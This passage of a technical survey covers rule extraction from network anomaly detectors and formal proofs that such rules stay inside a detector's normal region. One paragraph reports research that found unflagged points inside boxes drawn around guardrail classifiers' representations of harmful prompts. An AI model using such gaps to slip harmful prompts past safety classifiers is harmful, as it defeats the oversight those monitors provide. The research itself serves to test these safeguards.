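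Published comparisons of Barbado's method contradict each other. Li and colleagues report a fidelity of 0.07 for it with a one-class SVM on CIC-IDS2017, and attribute such failures to the lack of flagged examples in clean training data. Several of the same researchers worked on *Dissect Black Box* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a new extraction method, SCD-Tree. That paper reports a fidelity of 0.997 for Barbado's method with the same type of detector and the same numbers of normal and attack flows. The two experiments split the data differently and may have used different SVM settings. Scores for competing methods evidently depend so much on the setup that a certifier should rerun the comparison on the detector in question.

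SCD-Tree also starts with a tree that splits on the detector's output. In each leaf, it fits a Gaussian process, a model that predicts a value at every point along with its uncertainty. The training labels are 1 for flows the detector accepts and 0 for flows it flags. A point belongs to the normal region if its predicted label μ(x) is high and its uncertainty σ(x) is low. Far from the training flows, the prediction falls towards 0 and the uncertainty rises, so this region stays close to the data, which would be a good property for a certificate.

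The method loses this property when it turns the region into a range for each feature, because the resulting box again includes places far from any flow. The conversion is also unclear, because the published formula sets the limits at the lowest value of μ − σ² and the highest value of μ + σ², which are predicted labels, not packet lengths or durations. On CIC-IDS2017, Zhang and colleagues report fidelity between 0.943 and 0.997 for the four types of detector. Adding the Gaussian process raised fidelity from 0.843 to 0.943 for the autoencoder, so the step helps in practice.

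*Rules Refine the Riddle*, by Han and colleagues (CCS security conference, 2024), presents another method for explaining a whole anomaly detector. Fu and colleagues group it with the 2023 method because both require training and probing a separate detector first and produce rules that may disagree with that detector on some flows.

*Ano2Rule* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent version of the 2023 method. It keeps the same tree, search and final rule, including the redundant disjunction, and mainly adds new uses for the rules. The distance between each of a flow's features and the rule's limits indicates which features mattered. The program can also move a flagged flow to the nearest region that the rules accept and report the changes required. That report is correct only if the detector also accepts the new position, and it may not do so near a corner of a box.

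*Ano2Rule* also repeats a proof that fitting rules to each leaf separately is nearly as good as fitting them all together. The proof assumes that the different kinds of traffic barely overlap and that the best rule for each leaf is already known. It supports fitting each leaf separately, but it doesn't show that the search finds good rules.

### Learning the boxes directly

IDSForge uses the rules themselves as the detector, so there is no gap between the two. Fu and colleagues train a network that takes a benign flow x and outputs a box, with lower and upper limits lⱼ and uⱼ for each feature j. The network also selects which features the rule should include. It is an autoencoder whose decoder g must reconstruct x from a random point z in the box. Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses.

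| Loss | What it measures | Effect on the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | squared error between x and g(z), averaged over the box | keeps the box consistent with x |
| Distribution | −Σ log(uⱼ − lⱼ) | widens it |
| Density | V/(n + ε), where V is the volume and n the number of benign flows inside | shrinks it towards dense areas |
| Interval | total width, plus terms that grow as the limits move away from x | keeps the limits close to x |
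| Entropy | how unevenly the margins around x are spread over the features | balances the margins |

The density loss counteracts the distribution loss, which rewards wider boxes. Doubling the width of one range lowers the distribution loss by log 2, but it also doubles the box's volume, so the density loss rises unless the wider box contains about twice as many benign flows. Without the density loss, F1 on CIC-IDS2017 fell by 27.5 percentage points because the boxes became too loose. None of the losses guarantees that a box contains the flow that produced it, so coverage still has to be measured on held-out flows.

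A compiler then merges overlapping boxes and translates them into rules for Suricata, a widely used intrusion detection engine. Each server has its own rules, and a flow that matches none of them raises an alert. Once the rules are in place, the neural network is no longer needed.

The eight features describe the timing, size and topology of a flow. With them, IDSForge reached F1 scores between 98.79 and 99.89 percent on six datasets, compared with at most 94.82 percent for the best competing detector trained only on benign traffic. Replacing the boxes with the same network's reconstruction error lowered the share of attacks detected by 21.75 percentage points.

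The F1 scores come from test sets with equal numbers of benign and malicious flows, but attacks are much rarer on a real network. On CIC-IDS2017, the rules caught 99.64 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.34 percent of benign flows. At these rates, if one flow in a thousand were an attack, only about 23 percent of alerts would be for actual attacks. F1 was also up to 2.11 points lower in live tests, because Suricata computes the features incrementally and gets slightly different values. A certificate based on offline features may therefore not apply to the deployed rules.

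SCD-Tree, the best surrogate in the study's comparison with an autoencoder, disagreed with that network on 5.25 to 7.17 percent of flows. IDSForge avoids such disagreement, which helps an operator who is free to choose a new detector. But its rules describe only IDSForge itself, so they don't help someone who has to certify a network already in use. IDSForge also needed 15,850 rules for CIC-IDS2017, while the 2024 method in *Genos* extracted fewer than 30 per detector on the traffic it tested. An engineer can read any one of IDSForge's rules but couldn't realistically review them all.

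### What the four theorems prove

Fu and colleagues prove four results about their boxes, the first of which concerns the density loss. If we shrink a box until it fits tightly around the flows it contains, the count n stays the same and the volume can't grow, so the loss can't rise. They also claim that every box with the lowest loss is tight, which isn't quite true. A box with zero width in one feature has zero volume, and hence the lowest possible loss, however far it extends in the others. A box around a single flow also has zero volume, so the density loss alone would shrink every rule to a point. Training prevents this by adding the other four losses, so the theorem, which covers only the density loss, doesn't describe the boxes that training produces.

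This theorem has a second part, about a smooth approximation that replaces the count n during training. The error is at most

2k · b · e^(−Δ/τ)

where k is the number of features in the rule, b the number of flows in a training batch, τ = 0.05 a smoothing constant and Δ the distance from the box's boundary to the nearest flow. The paper's example is Δ = 0.3, which makes the exponential smaller than 0.003. With eight features and batches of 1,024 flows, however, the bound still allows an error of about 41 flows. A margin of 0.3 on both sides also requires each range to cover at least 60 percent of its feature's scale. And if the box is tight, as in the first part, some flows lie on its boundary, so Δ is zero and the bound is useless.

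The result about the compiler is more valuable to a certifier. It proves that merging the boxes leaves the accepted region unchanged, except possibly on the boxes' boundaries, so anything proved about the original boxes carries over to the shorter rule set with that exception. Although boundaries have no volume, inputs can fall exactly on them because many features are whole numbers. For example, a flow can have exactly 22 forward packets. If 22 is the upper limit u of a range, the original rule includes it, but the compiler's encoding, "at least l and less than u", does not. The certifier should therefore test values that lie exactly on the limits.

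Another theorem gives an exact safety margin. Let η be the distance from a flagged flow to the nearest rule, measured as the largest change needed in any single feature. The flow stays flagged as long as every feature changes by less than η, and some change of exactly η gets it accepted. For example, if packet lengths from 0 to 1,500 bytes are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and η is 0.08, an attacker who only has to change the packet length must change it by 120 bytes. Accepted flows have a similar margin, given by their distance to the edge of the rule. These margins measure how much a flow can change before the verdict does, not whether the verdict is correct, so a wrongly accepted attack can also have a large margin. The analysis also clips each feature to its range in the training data. A connection a hundred times longer than any in training is therefore treated as equal to the longest, and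 a rule that reaches the top of the range accepts it.

The last result covers updates. When operators confirm that too many alerts were false, IDSForge retrains on those flows and adds new boxes. Since it only adds boxes and the compiler preserves their union, every flow accepted before the update is still accepted afterwards, and the accepted region grows by at most the total volume of the new boxes. Fu and colleagues present this as protection against forgetting, but it also means that these updates cannot correct a rule that accepts attacks. An operator has to find such a rule and tighten or delete it by hand. If an attacker tricks an operator into confirming a malicious flow as benign, the resulting box also stays, and the researchers list manipulated feedback among the unsolved problems.

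None of the four theorems proves that every input inside a box is benign. That claim is false, since the rules let some attacks through in the tests. The theorems concern the geometry of the boxes and the training flows, but whether a flow is harmful depends on what someone is using it for.

### What rule volume measures

In another experiment, Fu and colleagues trained IDSForge on one day of benign traffic from CIC-IDS2017 and then added the other four days one at a time. F1 rose from 97.55 to 99.65 percent, while the "mean normalized rule volume" grew from 0.12 to 0.68. A volume of 0.68 does not necessarily mean that the rules cover 68 percent of normal traffic or of the input space.

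The reported number is the average volume of a rule, where volume is the product of the widths of the rule's ranges. It doesn't measure the size of the region the rules accept together, because it ignores how much they overlap. It also doesn't measure the share of traffic they accept, because a small box in a busy area can contain more flows than a large box elsewhere. The paper doesn't define "normalized". If the number were a share of the unit cube, an average rule using all eight features would allow about 95 percent of each feature's scale, which is hard to reconcile with rules that reject over 99 percent of attacks. The volumes are more likely relative to some reference, such as the largest rule.

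The increase shows only that the average rule became larger by this measure. Larger rules accept more unseen benign flows but may also accept more attacks. To measure how permissive the rule set is, a certifier could draw 10,000 points uniformly from the input space and count those that match at least one rule. The standard error of the share that match would be at most half a percentage point.

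## Proving that a rule stays inside the normal region

An extraction method that queries a detector tests finitely many points, so it can miss a corner of a box that the detector would flag. IDSForge's margin theorem doesn't fill this gap, because it measures distances to the rules' own edges. A containment proof has to cover every input in the box. Let a(x) be the detector's score, which rises as x looks less normal, and t its threshold. The certifier searches for an input x with

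x in the box and a(x) > t

If an input satisfies the rule but the detector flags it as abnormal, the rule does not stay inside the normal region. Anyone can confirm this by running the detector once on that input. If the certifier can show that no such input exists, the rule is certified. If the search runs out of time first, the question remains open.

Verifiers carry out such searches on neural networks. *AutoSpec*, a 2024 method for generating network specifications, uses boxes partly because leading verifiers handle them efficiently. Extracted rules are also boxes, so their shape suits these verifiers. However, according to *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025), verification has mostly concerned small cubes around individual data points. An extracted rule usually covers a much larger region, and the bounds that verifiers calculate get looser as the box grows.

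### Two regions with simple geometry

For a Gaussian detector, a certifier can do the search by hand. The squared Mahalanobis distance along any straight line is a parabola that opens upwards, so its maximum on any segment is at one of the ends. Its maximum over a box is therefore at a corner.

In the earlier example, packet count and total bytes are both standardised and have a correlation of 0.9. If the data are Gaussian, 95 percent of inputs have a squared distance of at most 5.99 and lie in a narrow ellipse along the diagonal. A rule that lets both features range from −2 to 2 includes the corner (2, −2), whose squared distance is 80, so the rule extends outside the normal region. More than half of the area of the rule's box lies outside the ellipse.

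The simplest repair is to shrink the box. For a centred square with half-width h, the worst corner is (h, −h), with a squared distance of 20h². This is within the limit if h is at most √(5.99/20), or about 0.55. The smaller square lies inside the normal region, but it contains only 29 percent of normal inputs, compared with 94 percent for the original box.

More boxes recover some of the loss. Squares with half-width 0.515 around (0.8, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.8) also fit inside the ellipse. Slanted constraints, which limit a combination of features, do better still:

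−3.37 ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3.37 and −0.77 ≤ x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.77

The squared distance equals (x₁ + x₂)²/3.8 + (x₁ − x₂)²/0.2, so under this rule it is at most 5.95.

| Rule | Normal inputs that match | Inside the ellipse? |
|---|---|---|
| Box from −2 to 2 | 94% | no |
| Largest centred square | 29% | yes |
| Three overlapping squares | 64% | yes |
| Two slanted constraints | 84% | yes |

An engineer can still read the slanted rule. Its second part requires packet count and total bytes to be about equally far above or below their averages.

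Boxes fit round regions much less well as the number of features grows. If the normal region is a ball in ten dimensions, 99.75 percent of the volume of the smallest box around it lies outside the normal region, and the largest cube inside it fills only 0.4 percent of the ball. If the features are independent standard Gaussians and the ball holds 95 percent of inputs, its radius is 4.28. The table shows the effect of growing a centred cube from the largest that fits inside the ball to the smallest that encloses it.

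| Half-width of the cube | Normal inputs that match | Share of the cube outside the ball |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 14% | none |
| 2.00 | 63% | about 10% |
| 2.80 | 95% | about 86% |
| 4.28 | over 99.9% | 99.75% |

One extra condition improves this trade-off. The rule lets each feature range from −2 to 2, but also requires the absolute values of all ten features to add up to at most 9.15. Each squared feature is at most twice its absolute value, so the squares add up to at most 18.3, just under the squared radius of 18.31. The rule therefore stays inside the ball, and it matches about 56 percent of normal inputs, four times as many as the cube.

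### Interval propagation

A neural network's highest score need not be at a corner of the box. Interval propagation instead calculates a range for each unit that is certain to contain its value for every input in the box. A weighted sum is highest when inputs with positive weights are at their upper limits and inputs with negative weights are at their lower limits. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the range of its output.

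Consider a tiny autoencoder with two non-negative features. Its only hidden unit computes h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and it reconstructs both features as h/2. The score is the sum of the absolute errors,

|x₁ − h/2| + |x₂ − h/2|

and the detector flags inputs that score above 1.5. *Enhancing Rover Mobility Monitoring* (2024) uses the same type of score for the Curiosity rover on Mars, with a threshold that 99.9 percent of the training data stay below.

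Suppose a rule lets both features range from 1 to 2. Their sum is between 2 and 4, so h is too, and each reconstructed value is between 1 and 2. The error for each feature is at most 1 in absolute value, so the score is at most 2. This bound is above 1.5, so the check doesn't prove that the rule stays inside the normal region.

The rule is nevertheless correct, because for non-negative features the score simplifies to |x₁ − x₂|, which is at most 1 in this box. The bound is loose because interval propagation treats a feature and its reconstruction as unrelated. It allows x₁ = 2 with a reconstructed value of 1, even though the reconstructed value can be 1 only if both features are 1.

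Smaller boxes reduce this error. Cutting both ranges at 1.5 gives four squares. In the two squares on the diagonal, each error is at most 0.5 and the score is at most 1. In the other two, each error is at most 0.75 and the score is at most 1.5. The score cannot exceed the threshold in any square, so the rule is certified.

Reasoning backwards from the output can also help. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1994) does this with validity-interval analysis. To prove a rule, one assumes that some input in the box violates it, expresses this as a range on the output, and tightens the ranges of all units by working forwards and backwards through the network. If a range becomes empty, no input in the box violates the rule.

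In the autoencoder, a score above 1.5 would require both errors to exceed 0.5, since neither can exceed 1. Suppose x₁ is more than 0.5 above its reconstructed value. The reconstructed value is at least 1, so x₁ is above 1.5. Since x₁ is at most 2, the reconstructed value is below 1.5. Then h is below 3, so x₂ is below 1.5. But h is also above 2.5, so the reconstructed value is between 1.25 and 1.5, and x₂ differs from it by less than 0.5. This contradicts the requirement that both errors exceed 0.5. The opposite case, where x₁ is more than 0.5 below its reconstructed value, leads to a contradiction in the same way, so the rule holds without splitting the box.

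Thrun tightens the ranges with linear programming, which finds the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. The method treats each layer of weights separately, and Thrun notes that the resulting ranges can be too wide to confirm some correct rules.

Current tools reduce this problem by carrying linear formulas through the network instead of plain ranges. In our box the sum x₁ + x₂ is always positive, so h equals x₁ + x₂ exactly. Substituting this formula gives errors of (x₁ − x₂)/2 and (x₂ − x₁)/2, whose maximum over the box is 1, the correct value.

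A ReLU whose input z can be positive or negative needs an approximation. If z lies between −1 and 3, the output is at most 0.75(z + 1), the straight line that joins the function's values at the two ends. At z = 0 this upper bound is 0.75, although the true output is 0. Such gaps can add up over many units, and a wider box usually means more units whose inputs can change sign.

### Exact solving

An exact solver removes the gaps by treating the two cases of each ReLU separately. A mixed-integer program gives each uncertain ReLU a variable b that can only be 0 or 1. For an input z between −1 and 3, the constraints are

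h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 3b, h ≤ z + (1 − b)

The constraints force h = z if b = 1, and h = 0 and z ≤ 0 if b = 0. The numbers −1 and 3 come from interval propagation, so it is still useful as a first step. The absolute value |e| equals ReLU(e) + ReLU(−e), so the program can also include the autoencoder's score. The solver then maximises the score over the box, and containment holds if the maximum is at most t.

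A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver treats the same cases as logical alternatives. It takes the network, the box and the condition a(x) > t, and if it returns "unsatisfiable", the rule is certified. If the rule allowed x₁ to go up to 3, either type of solver could return the counterexample (3, 1), which has a score of 2.

The leading verifiers combine approximation with case splitting, a procedure called branch and bound. They calculate a linear bound for the whole problem and, if it is inconclusive, pick a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative and solve the two cases separately. The ReLU is exactly linear in each case, which usually tightens the bounds. Once every ReLU's input has a fixed sign, no approximation is needed. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* that the bounds nearly always improve from one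 split to the next. Their method therefore makes several splits before recalculating a bound, which cut average verification time by 17 to 30 percent on image classifiers.

### Which method suits which detector

ReLU autoencoders work with all of these methods if the score is a sum of absolute errors. A sum of squared errors is harder because it is quadratic even after the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed. The certifier can bound each error separately and add the squares of the bounds, or use a solver that handles quadratic functions. Formal work on autoencoders is fairly recent. *Safety and Robustness Verification of Autoencoder-Based Regression Models using the NNV Tool* (2022) presents its method as the first of its kind. The method checks whether a reconstructed signal stays within set limits when the input contains sudden spikes.

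For a single Gaussian, checking every corner of the box gives an exact answer. Eight features give 256 corners, but 80 give about 10²⁴, so the certifier needs a bound or a branching search unless the features are uncorrelated. If they are uncorrelated, the worst corner is the one where each feature is at the limit farther from its mean. For a mixture of Gaussians, the density anywhere in the box is at least the sum of the lowest values that its components reach there, so the rule is certified if this sum is above the density threshold. The same argument works for a one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel, because its weights are never negative.

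An isolation forest, or any other ensemble of trees, gives the same score to all inputs in a cell between cuts. For each tree, the certifier can find the shortest path that any input in the box follows. The average of these lengths gives an upper limit on the anomaly score within the box. This limit may be too high, because the shortest path in one tree might require a duration below 3 seconds and the shortest path in another a duration above 7. A mixed-integer or SMT solver can exclude such combinations by using the same variable for each cut across all trees.

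With a nearest-neighbour test and k = 1, the certifier accepts a rule if one ball around a training example contains every corner of the rule's box. Otherwise, it can split the box until each piece fits inside some ball. This is practical when there are few features, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of features. With k = 5, each piece has to fit inside each of five balls.

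Normalising flows can be difficult because of the stretching term in their density, a difficulty that VeriFlow's architecture avoids by design.

### Growing rules that come with a proof

Instead of testing finished rules, a program can build them from proofs. Thrun starts from a single input, enlarges the box around it by small amounts, and keeps an enlargement only if validity-interval analysis still confirms the rule. In one experiment, a network modelled a robot arm, and the rules had to separate safe joint angles from those that would drive the arm into the table. One of the extracted rules was

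second joint ≤ 90.5° and third joint ≤ 27.3° ⇒ safe

This rule covers 17.1 percent of all configurations. Thrun's method removed eight of the ten original limits, and it removes a limit only if the proof still works without it. The search of Li and colleagues, by contrast, drops a feature when the score appears to change little nearby.

Covering the space near the boundary between safe and unsafe angles took many more rules. The first 10 rules covered 30.2 percent of the space, the first 1,000 covered 61.6 percent, and 10,000 covered 84.4 percent. Because each rule is a box, no finite number of rules can completely fill a region with a curved boundary.

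*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) uses slanted constraints instead. Its tool, PREMAP2, calculates a linear formula that never exceeds the margin by which the network accepts an input. Wherever the formula is at least 0, the network must accept, so the inequality "formula ≥ 0" is a certified rule. The tool splits the problem into cases and finds a new inequality for each until the rules fill a chosen share of the accepted region.

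One test used a detector with two features and normal data in two separate clusters. In 6.9 seconds, the tool found rules that filled 90 percent of the detector's normal region. It also calculated an outer limit beyond which every input is certain to be abnormal. Inputs between the rules and this limit remain undecided. On a network that controls a simulated lunar lander, the tool filled 75 percent of the region for one action in 30 seconds, using about 172 pieces. On a harder control task, it filled only 47 percent in ten minutes, using more than 1,400 pieces.

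In these results the containment proof is exact, but the coverage is an estimate from random samples. Unless users supply weights, coverage also measures volume rather than the share of normal traffic. The rules may be hard to read because PREMAP2 often splits on the sign of a hidden unit, so the conditions can refer to the network's internals. Splitting on input features avoids this but becomes slow with many features.

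Boxes drawn around examples without a proof can score well on test data and still fail an exact check. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes such a case for guardrail classifiers, which flag harmful prompts to language models. The researchers drew boxes around the classifiers' internal representations of harmful prompts, then searched the boxes for points that the classifier would not flag, and found some for all three models. Using several smaller boxes instead of one gave a tighter fit, but the search still found counterexamples. These are points in the space of internal representations, so there may be no actual prompt that produces them.

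### Worst-case difficulty

Wurm proved that checking rules on ReLU networks is co-NP-complete. This result applies directly to containment when the network is the detector and the rule's conclusion is that the detector's score stays within the threshold.

Being in co-NP means that every false rule has a short disproof that a computer can check quickly. The disproof lists which ReLUs are active and which of the rule's linear conditions hold at some counterexample. With these fixed, the network is linear, so linear programming can quickly find a matching input.

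Wurm translates a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network to show that the problem is as hard as any in co-NP. The puzzle is to decide whether all the clauses in a given list, each of a form such as "A or B or not C", can be true at once.

1. Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1. One unit outputs 2x − 1, cut off below 0 and above 1, and represents "true". Another does the same with 1 − 2x and represents "false". At most one of them can be positive.
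2. Each clause adds up its three units and cuts the result off at 1.
3. With q clauses, the network outputs ReLU(sum of the clauses − (q − 1)).

If some choice satisfies all the clauses, the corresponding inputs of 0 and 1 make every clause equal 1, and the output is 1. If no choice does, rounding each x in any input to 0 or 1 leaves some clause unsatisfied. That clause's three units are all 0, so the sum is at most q − 1 and the output is 0. The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" therefore holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast method for checking rules would solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

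The rule in this proof is a single box, so checking is hard even for simple rules. An approximate answer is also hard to compute, because the output either is 0 everywhere or reaches 1 somewhere. Wurm proves that checking slanted constraints is also co-NP-complete, so they do not make the problem harder in this sense.

The theorem concerns the hardest networks, and the ones a certifier meets may be much easier to check. With K uncertain ReLUs, branch and bound could need 2ᴷ cases, but Ren and colleagues report search trees of 163 to 2,535 nodes, depending on the network. A certifier can make checking easier by choosing a smaller detector or dividing a rule into smaller boxes, in which fewer ReLUs change sign. A timeout isn't evidence that the rule is false, but the certificate has to leave out that rule or the undecided part of its box.

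Wurm's analysis also assumes exact arithmetic, but real networks and many solvers round their results. So if the highest score is very close to the threshold, the certifier should shrink the box slightly.

### Detectors with built-in guarantees

Researchers have also designed detectors that are easier to prove things about. Most of this work uses image classifiers and treats an input as abnormal when the classifier's highest class probability is low. The proofs usually show that every input near a given image from outside the normal data is also flagged as abnormal, so an attacker cannot make that image look normal with small changes. Containment instead requires a proof that every input the rule covers is normal.

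An ordinary ReLU classifier almost always becomes more confident far from its training data. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, correct this with two Gaussian mixtures, one fitted to normal images and a wider one fitted to a broad collection of other images. The final confidence follows the classifier's where the normal density dominates and approaches 1/M, a uniform guess among M classes, where the wider density dominates.

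For example, suppose there are ten classes, the normal density is a standard Gaussian in one dimension, and the other has a standard deviation of 2. If both sources are equally likely and the classifier is completely certain, the final confidence is 70 percent at 0 and 10.4 percent at 4, and it approaches 10 percent farther out. This property helps rule extraction because it limits how far the normal region extends, so a rule that allows connections a thousand times longer than any in training could not pass a containment check.

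The mixtures also limit confidence across a whole ball of inputs. Meinke and Hein calculated such balls around images of random noise and searched inside them for images that other detectors would mistake for normal ones. One of these detectors was outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain about images from outside the normal data. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, it had an AUROC of 0.988 on plain noise but 0 on the worst images in the balls.

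*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) found that this method gives no useful guarantee for small pixel changes to realistic foreign images. The paper instead trains classifiers with interval propagation, which calculates an upper limit on confidence within a small cube around each foreign training image. Training adjusts the weights to lower that limit. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as normal and CIFAR-100 as foreign, where each pixel value can change by 1 percent of its scale.

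| Training method | Unchanged images | Strongest attack found | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
| Limits on the easiest 80% of foreign images | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| Limits on all foreign images | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

Stronger guarantees made detection worse on unchanged images. In the last row, however, the proven minimum almost equals the result of the strongest attack, so interval propagation can be quite precise on a network trained for it. Someone free to choose a detector for rule certification could likewise train it to have tight bounds over large boxes.

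Interval propagation works poorly on deep networks, which limited the accuracy of these classifiers. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) therefore leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a separate, smaller network to estimate the probability that an input is normal. With ten classes, if this probability is at most 0.3 throughout a cube, the combined confidence there is at most 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.37, whatever the classifier outputs. In a later comparison on CIFAR-10, this design was 95.5 percent accurate, compared with 90.1 percent for the 2020 method, and had a similar guaranteed AUROC.

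That comparison comes from *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023), which adds a guarantee for any classifier by averaging its output over many noisy copies of the input. If the noise has standard deviation σ, moving the input by a distance r changes this average by at most about 0.8r/σ. The guarantee applies only to the averaged classifier, and it holds only with high probability because the number of copies is finite.

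Their guaranteed AUROC should be treated with caution. The published limit on confidence exceeds 1, and so provides no information, when the averaged confidence is above about 0.66. When the averaged confidence is 0.5 or lower, the evaluation assigns the input a score of 0 without proving that nearby inputs also have low confidence. One could avoid both problems by fixing r in advance and adding 0.8r/σ to the confidence of every foreign input.

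Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, also score noisy copies, but they take the median and raise the score of inputs whose results are stable. They improved AUROC under attack by up to 40 points over earlier methods. They tested this resistance empirically and did not prove it, so a stronger attack might still succeed.

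### The detector and the true distribution

Every containment proof in this section shows only that a rule stays inside the detector's normal region, which can extend far beyond the true distribution of normal inputs. For example, the tiny autoencoder reconstructs (1,000, 1,000) perfectly, so it gives that input a score of 0 even if no training value was above 3. A rule that only requires the two features to differ by at most 1.5 lies entirely inside this detector's normal region, and a solver would correctly certify it.

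Real autoencoders can behave the same way. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that they can reconstruct anomalies far outside the range of the training data, and recommends checking for this before use. A verifier can search for inputs outside that range that the detector accepts. If it finds any, the certifier can add limits on each feature to the definition of normal and repeat the containment check.

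Range limits would not fix a detector that accepts an empty gap between two groups of normal inputs. A proof that a box lies inside the accepted region is equally valid whether the box contains thousands of real flows or none. Evidence that the region matches real traffic has to come from data, and the proof does not strengthen that evidence.

The proof also depends on the detector's stored weights and threshold. If an operator loosens the threshold, the normal region grows and existing containment proofs remain valid. If the operator tightens the threshold or retrains the detector, the certifier must check the rules again.

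## Proving that a rule agrees with the network on all normal inputs

If the detector that defines normal is separate from the network, a containment proof gives no information about the network's output. A rule about a classifier also needs an agreement proof. Let N be the classifier, P the output that the rule states, and a(x) ≤ t the detector's condition for a normal input. The certifier searches for an input x with

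x in the box, a(x) ≤ t, and N(x) violating P

If no such input exists, the classifier gives the stated output on every normal input that matches the rule. The middle condition is redundant if the certifier has already proved containment. But many extracted boxes extend beyond the normal region, and for those, the condition stops the verifier from rejecting a rule because of a corner of the box where no real input occurs.

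The solvers from the previous section can handle the whole query if all three conditions are linear or piecewise linear. Boxes and ReLU classifiers usually are, so the hard part is describing the normal region in the same form.

### Abductive explanations

The strictest approach drops the middle condition and requires agreement on every possible input. An abductive explanation of a decision is a set of the input's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. Removing any value from the set would break this guarantee. Such an explanation is a rule whose ranges each contain a single value. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) surveys methods for computing these explanations and contrasts them with popular heuristics, which can produce the same explanation for an approved loan application and a declined one.

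These explanations can be long, partly because they have to hold for impossible inputs too. Cooper and Amgoud (2024) illustrate this in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* with two yes-or-no features, which we adapt here to network traffic. Suppose a classifier flags a connection if it completed a handshake or carried data. A connection that did neither is not flagged, and the explanation has to mention both features. But if a connection cannot carry data without a handshake, "no handshake" is enough.

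Constraints can also produce misleading explanations. Suppose another classifier uses only whether a connection carried data, and outputs "idle" if it did not. If the constraints rule out data without a handshake, then for a connection with neither, both "no data" and "no handshake" guarantee the output. The "no handshake" rule would pass an agreement check, but an engineer who read only that rule would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses the handshake.

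Cooper and Amgoud remove such explanations by comparing coverage, the set of possible inputs that an explanation matches. They keep an explanation only if no other valid one matches all the same inputs and more. "No data" also matches connections that completed a handshake and then stayed silent, so it replaces "no handshake". In one of their examples, the classifier copies its last feature, which is 1 exactly when at least half of the other features are 1. With 21 features, an input of all ones has 184,757 explanations if we only exclude impossible inputs, and the coverage test leaves one.

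Finding these explanations is harder than finding ordinary ones. Checking only a sample of the possible inputs takes much less computation, but the explanation that covers the most inputs in the sample may not cover the most in the full space.

A certifier can add known constraints on the inputs to the solver's query. For example, total bytes equal forward bytes plus backward bytes, and the mean packet length cannot exceed the maximum. These constraints are linear and need no density model. But they exclude only impossible inputs, so a flow can satisfy all of them and still be unlike any real traffic.

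*Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) defines the same-decision probability of an explanation as the chance that the classifier's decision stays the same when the features outside the explanation are drawn from a probability distribution over inputs. A logical guarantee requires this probability to be 1, so the explanation often has to include many features. Requiring a slightly lower probability can give a simpler explanation.

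Because the same-decision probability is hard to compute, they maximise the classifier's average output, which is easier for some combinations of classifier and distribution. If the decision threshold is T, the average output is E and the output never exceeds U, the same-decision probability is at least

(E − T)/(U − T)

This probability is at least 0.8 when T = 0.5, E = 0.9 and U = 1. An explanation with this guarantee could still fail on a fifth of the inputs it matches. Requiring agreement everywhere in a density level set is a middle option between this guarantee and agreement on every input, since it excludes only improbable inputs.

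### How VeriFlow describes the normal region

Abu Zaid and colleagues designed VeriFlow so that a verifier can use its level sets. Like any flow, it maps each input x to a point z in a latent space, where the points follow a simple base distribution. In most flows, the stretching term in the log-density varies with x, which makes the level sets complicated.

VeriFlow makes the stretching constant. Its main building block, additive coupling, splits the features into two groups u and v and computes

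u′ = u and v′ = v + m(u)

where m is a ReLU network. This step slides v by an amount that depends on u, which changes shapes but not volumes. It is also easy to undo by subtracting m(u). Further steps change which features slide, or apply an invertible linear map that stretches space equally everywhere. The stretching term is then the same number for every input, so x has a high density exactly when z does.

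The second design choice is the base distribution. A Gaussian has round level sets, which need quadratic constraints. VeriFlow can use a Laplace distribution instead, whose density is proportional to

e^(−(|z₁| + … + |z_d|))

The density depends only on the sum of the absolute values, so the level set that holds a share q of the distribution is

|z₁| + … + |z_d| ≤ r

for some radius r. This shape is called an L1 ball, and it has flat sides. In 100 dimensions it has 2¹⁰⁰ of them, but a solver doesn't have to list them. It can use one extra variable per dimension that is at least as large as |zᵢ|, and require these variables to add up to at most r.

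The verifier then treats the flow and the classifier as one network. It starts with all latent points in the ball, converts them into inputs, keeps those that match the rule and checks the classifier's outputs.

### An example with two features

With two latent dimensions, the probability that a Laplace sample lies in the ball of radius r is

1 − (1 + r)e^(−r)

For q = 0.9, this gives r ≈ 3.89. The ball is a diamond with corners on the axes, 3.89 from the centre, and is defined by the four inequalities ±z₁ ± z₂ ≤ 3.89.

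Suppose the flow produces the two features by

x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = z₂ + ReLU(z₁)

and the classifier outputs "download" when x₂ − x₁ + 2 is at least 0. The rule to check is

0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 3 ⇒ download

Without the flow, the verifier refutes this rule with the corner (3, 0), where the classifier's score is −1. The latent point for this corner is (3, −3), and the absolute values of its coordinates add up to 6. The corner is therefore outside the normal region and does not count against the rule.

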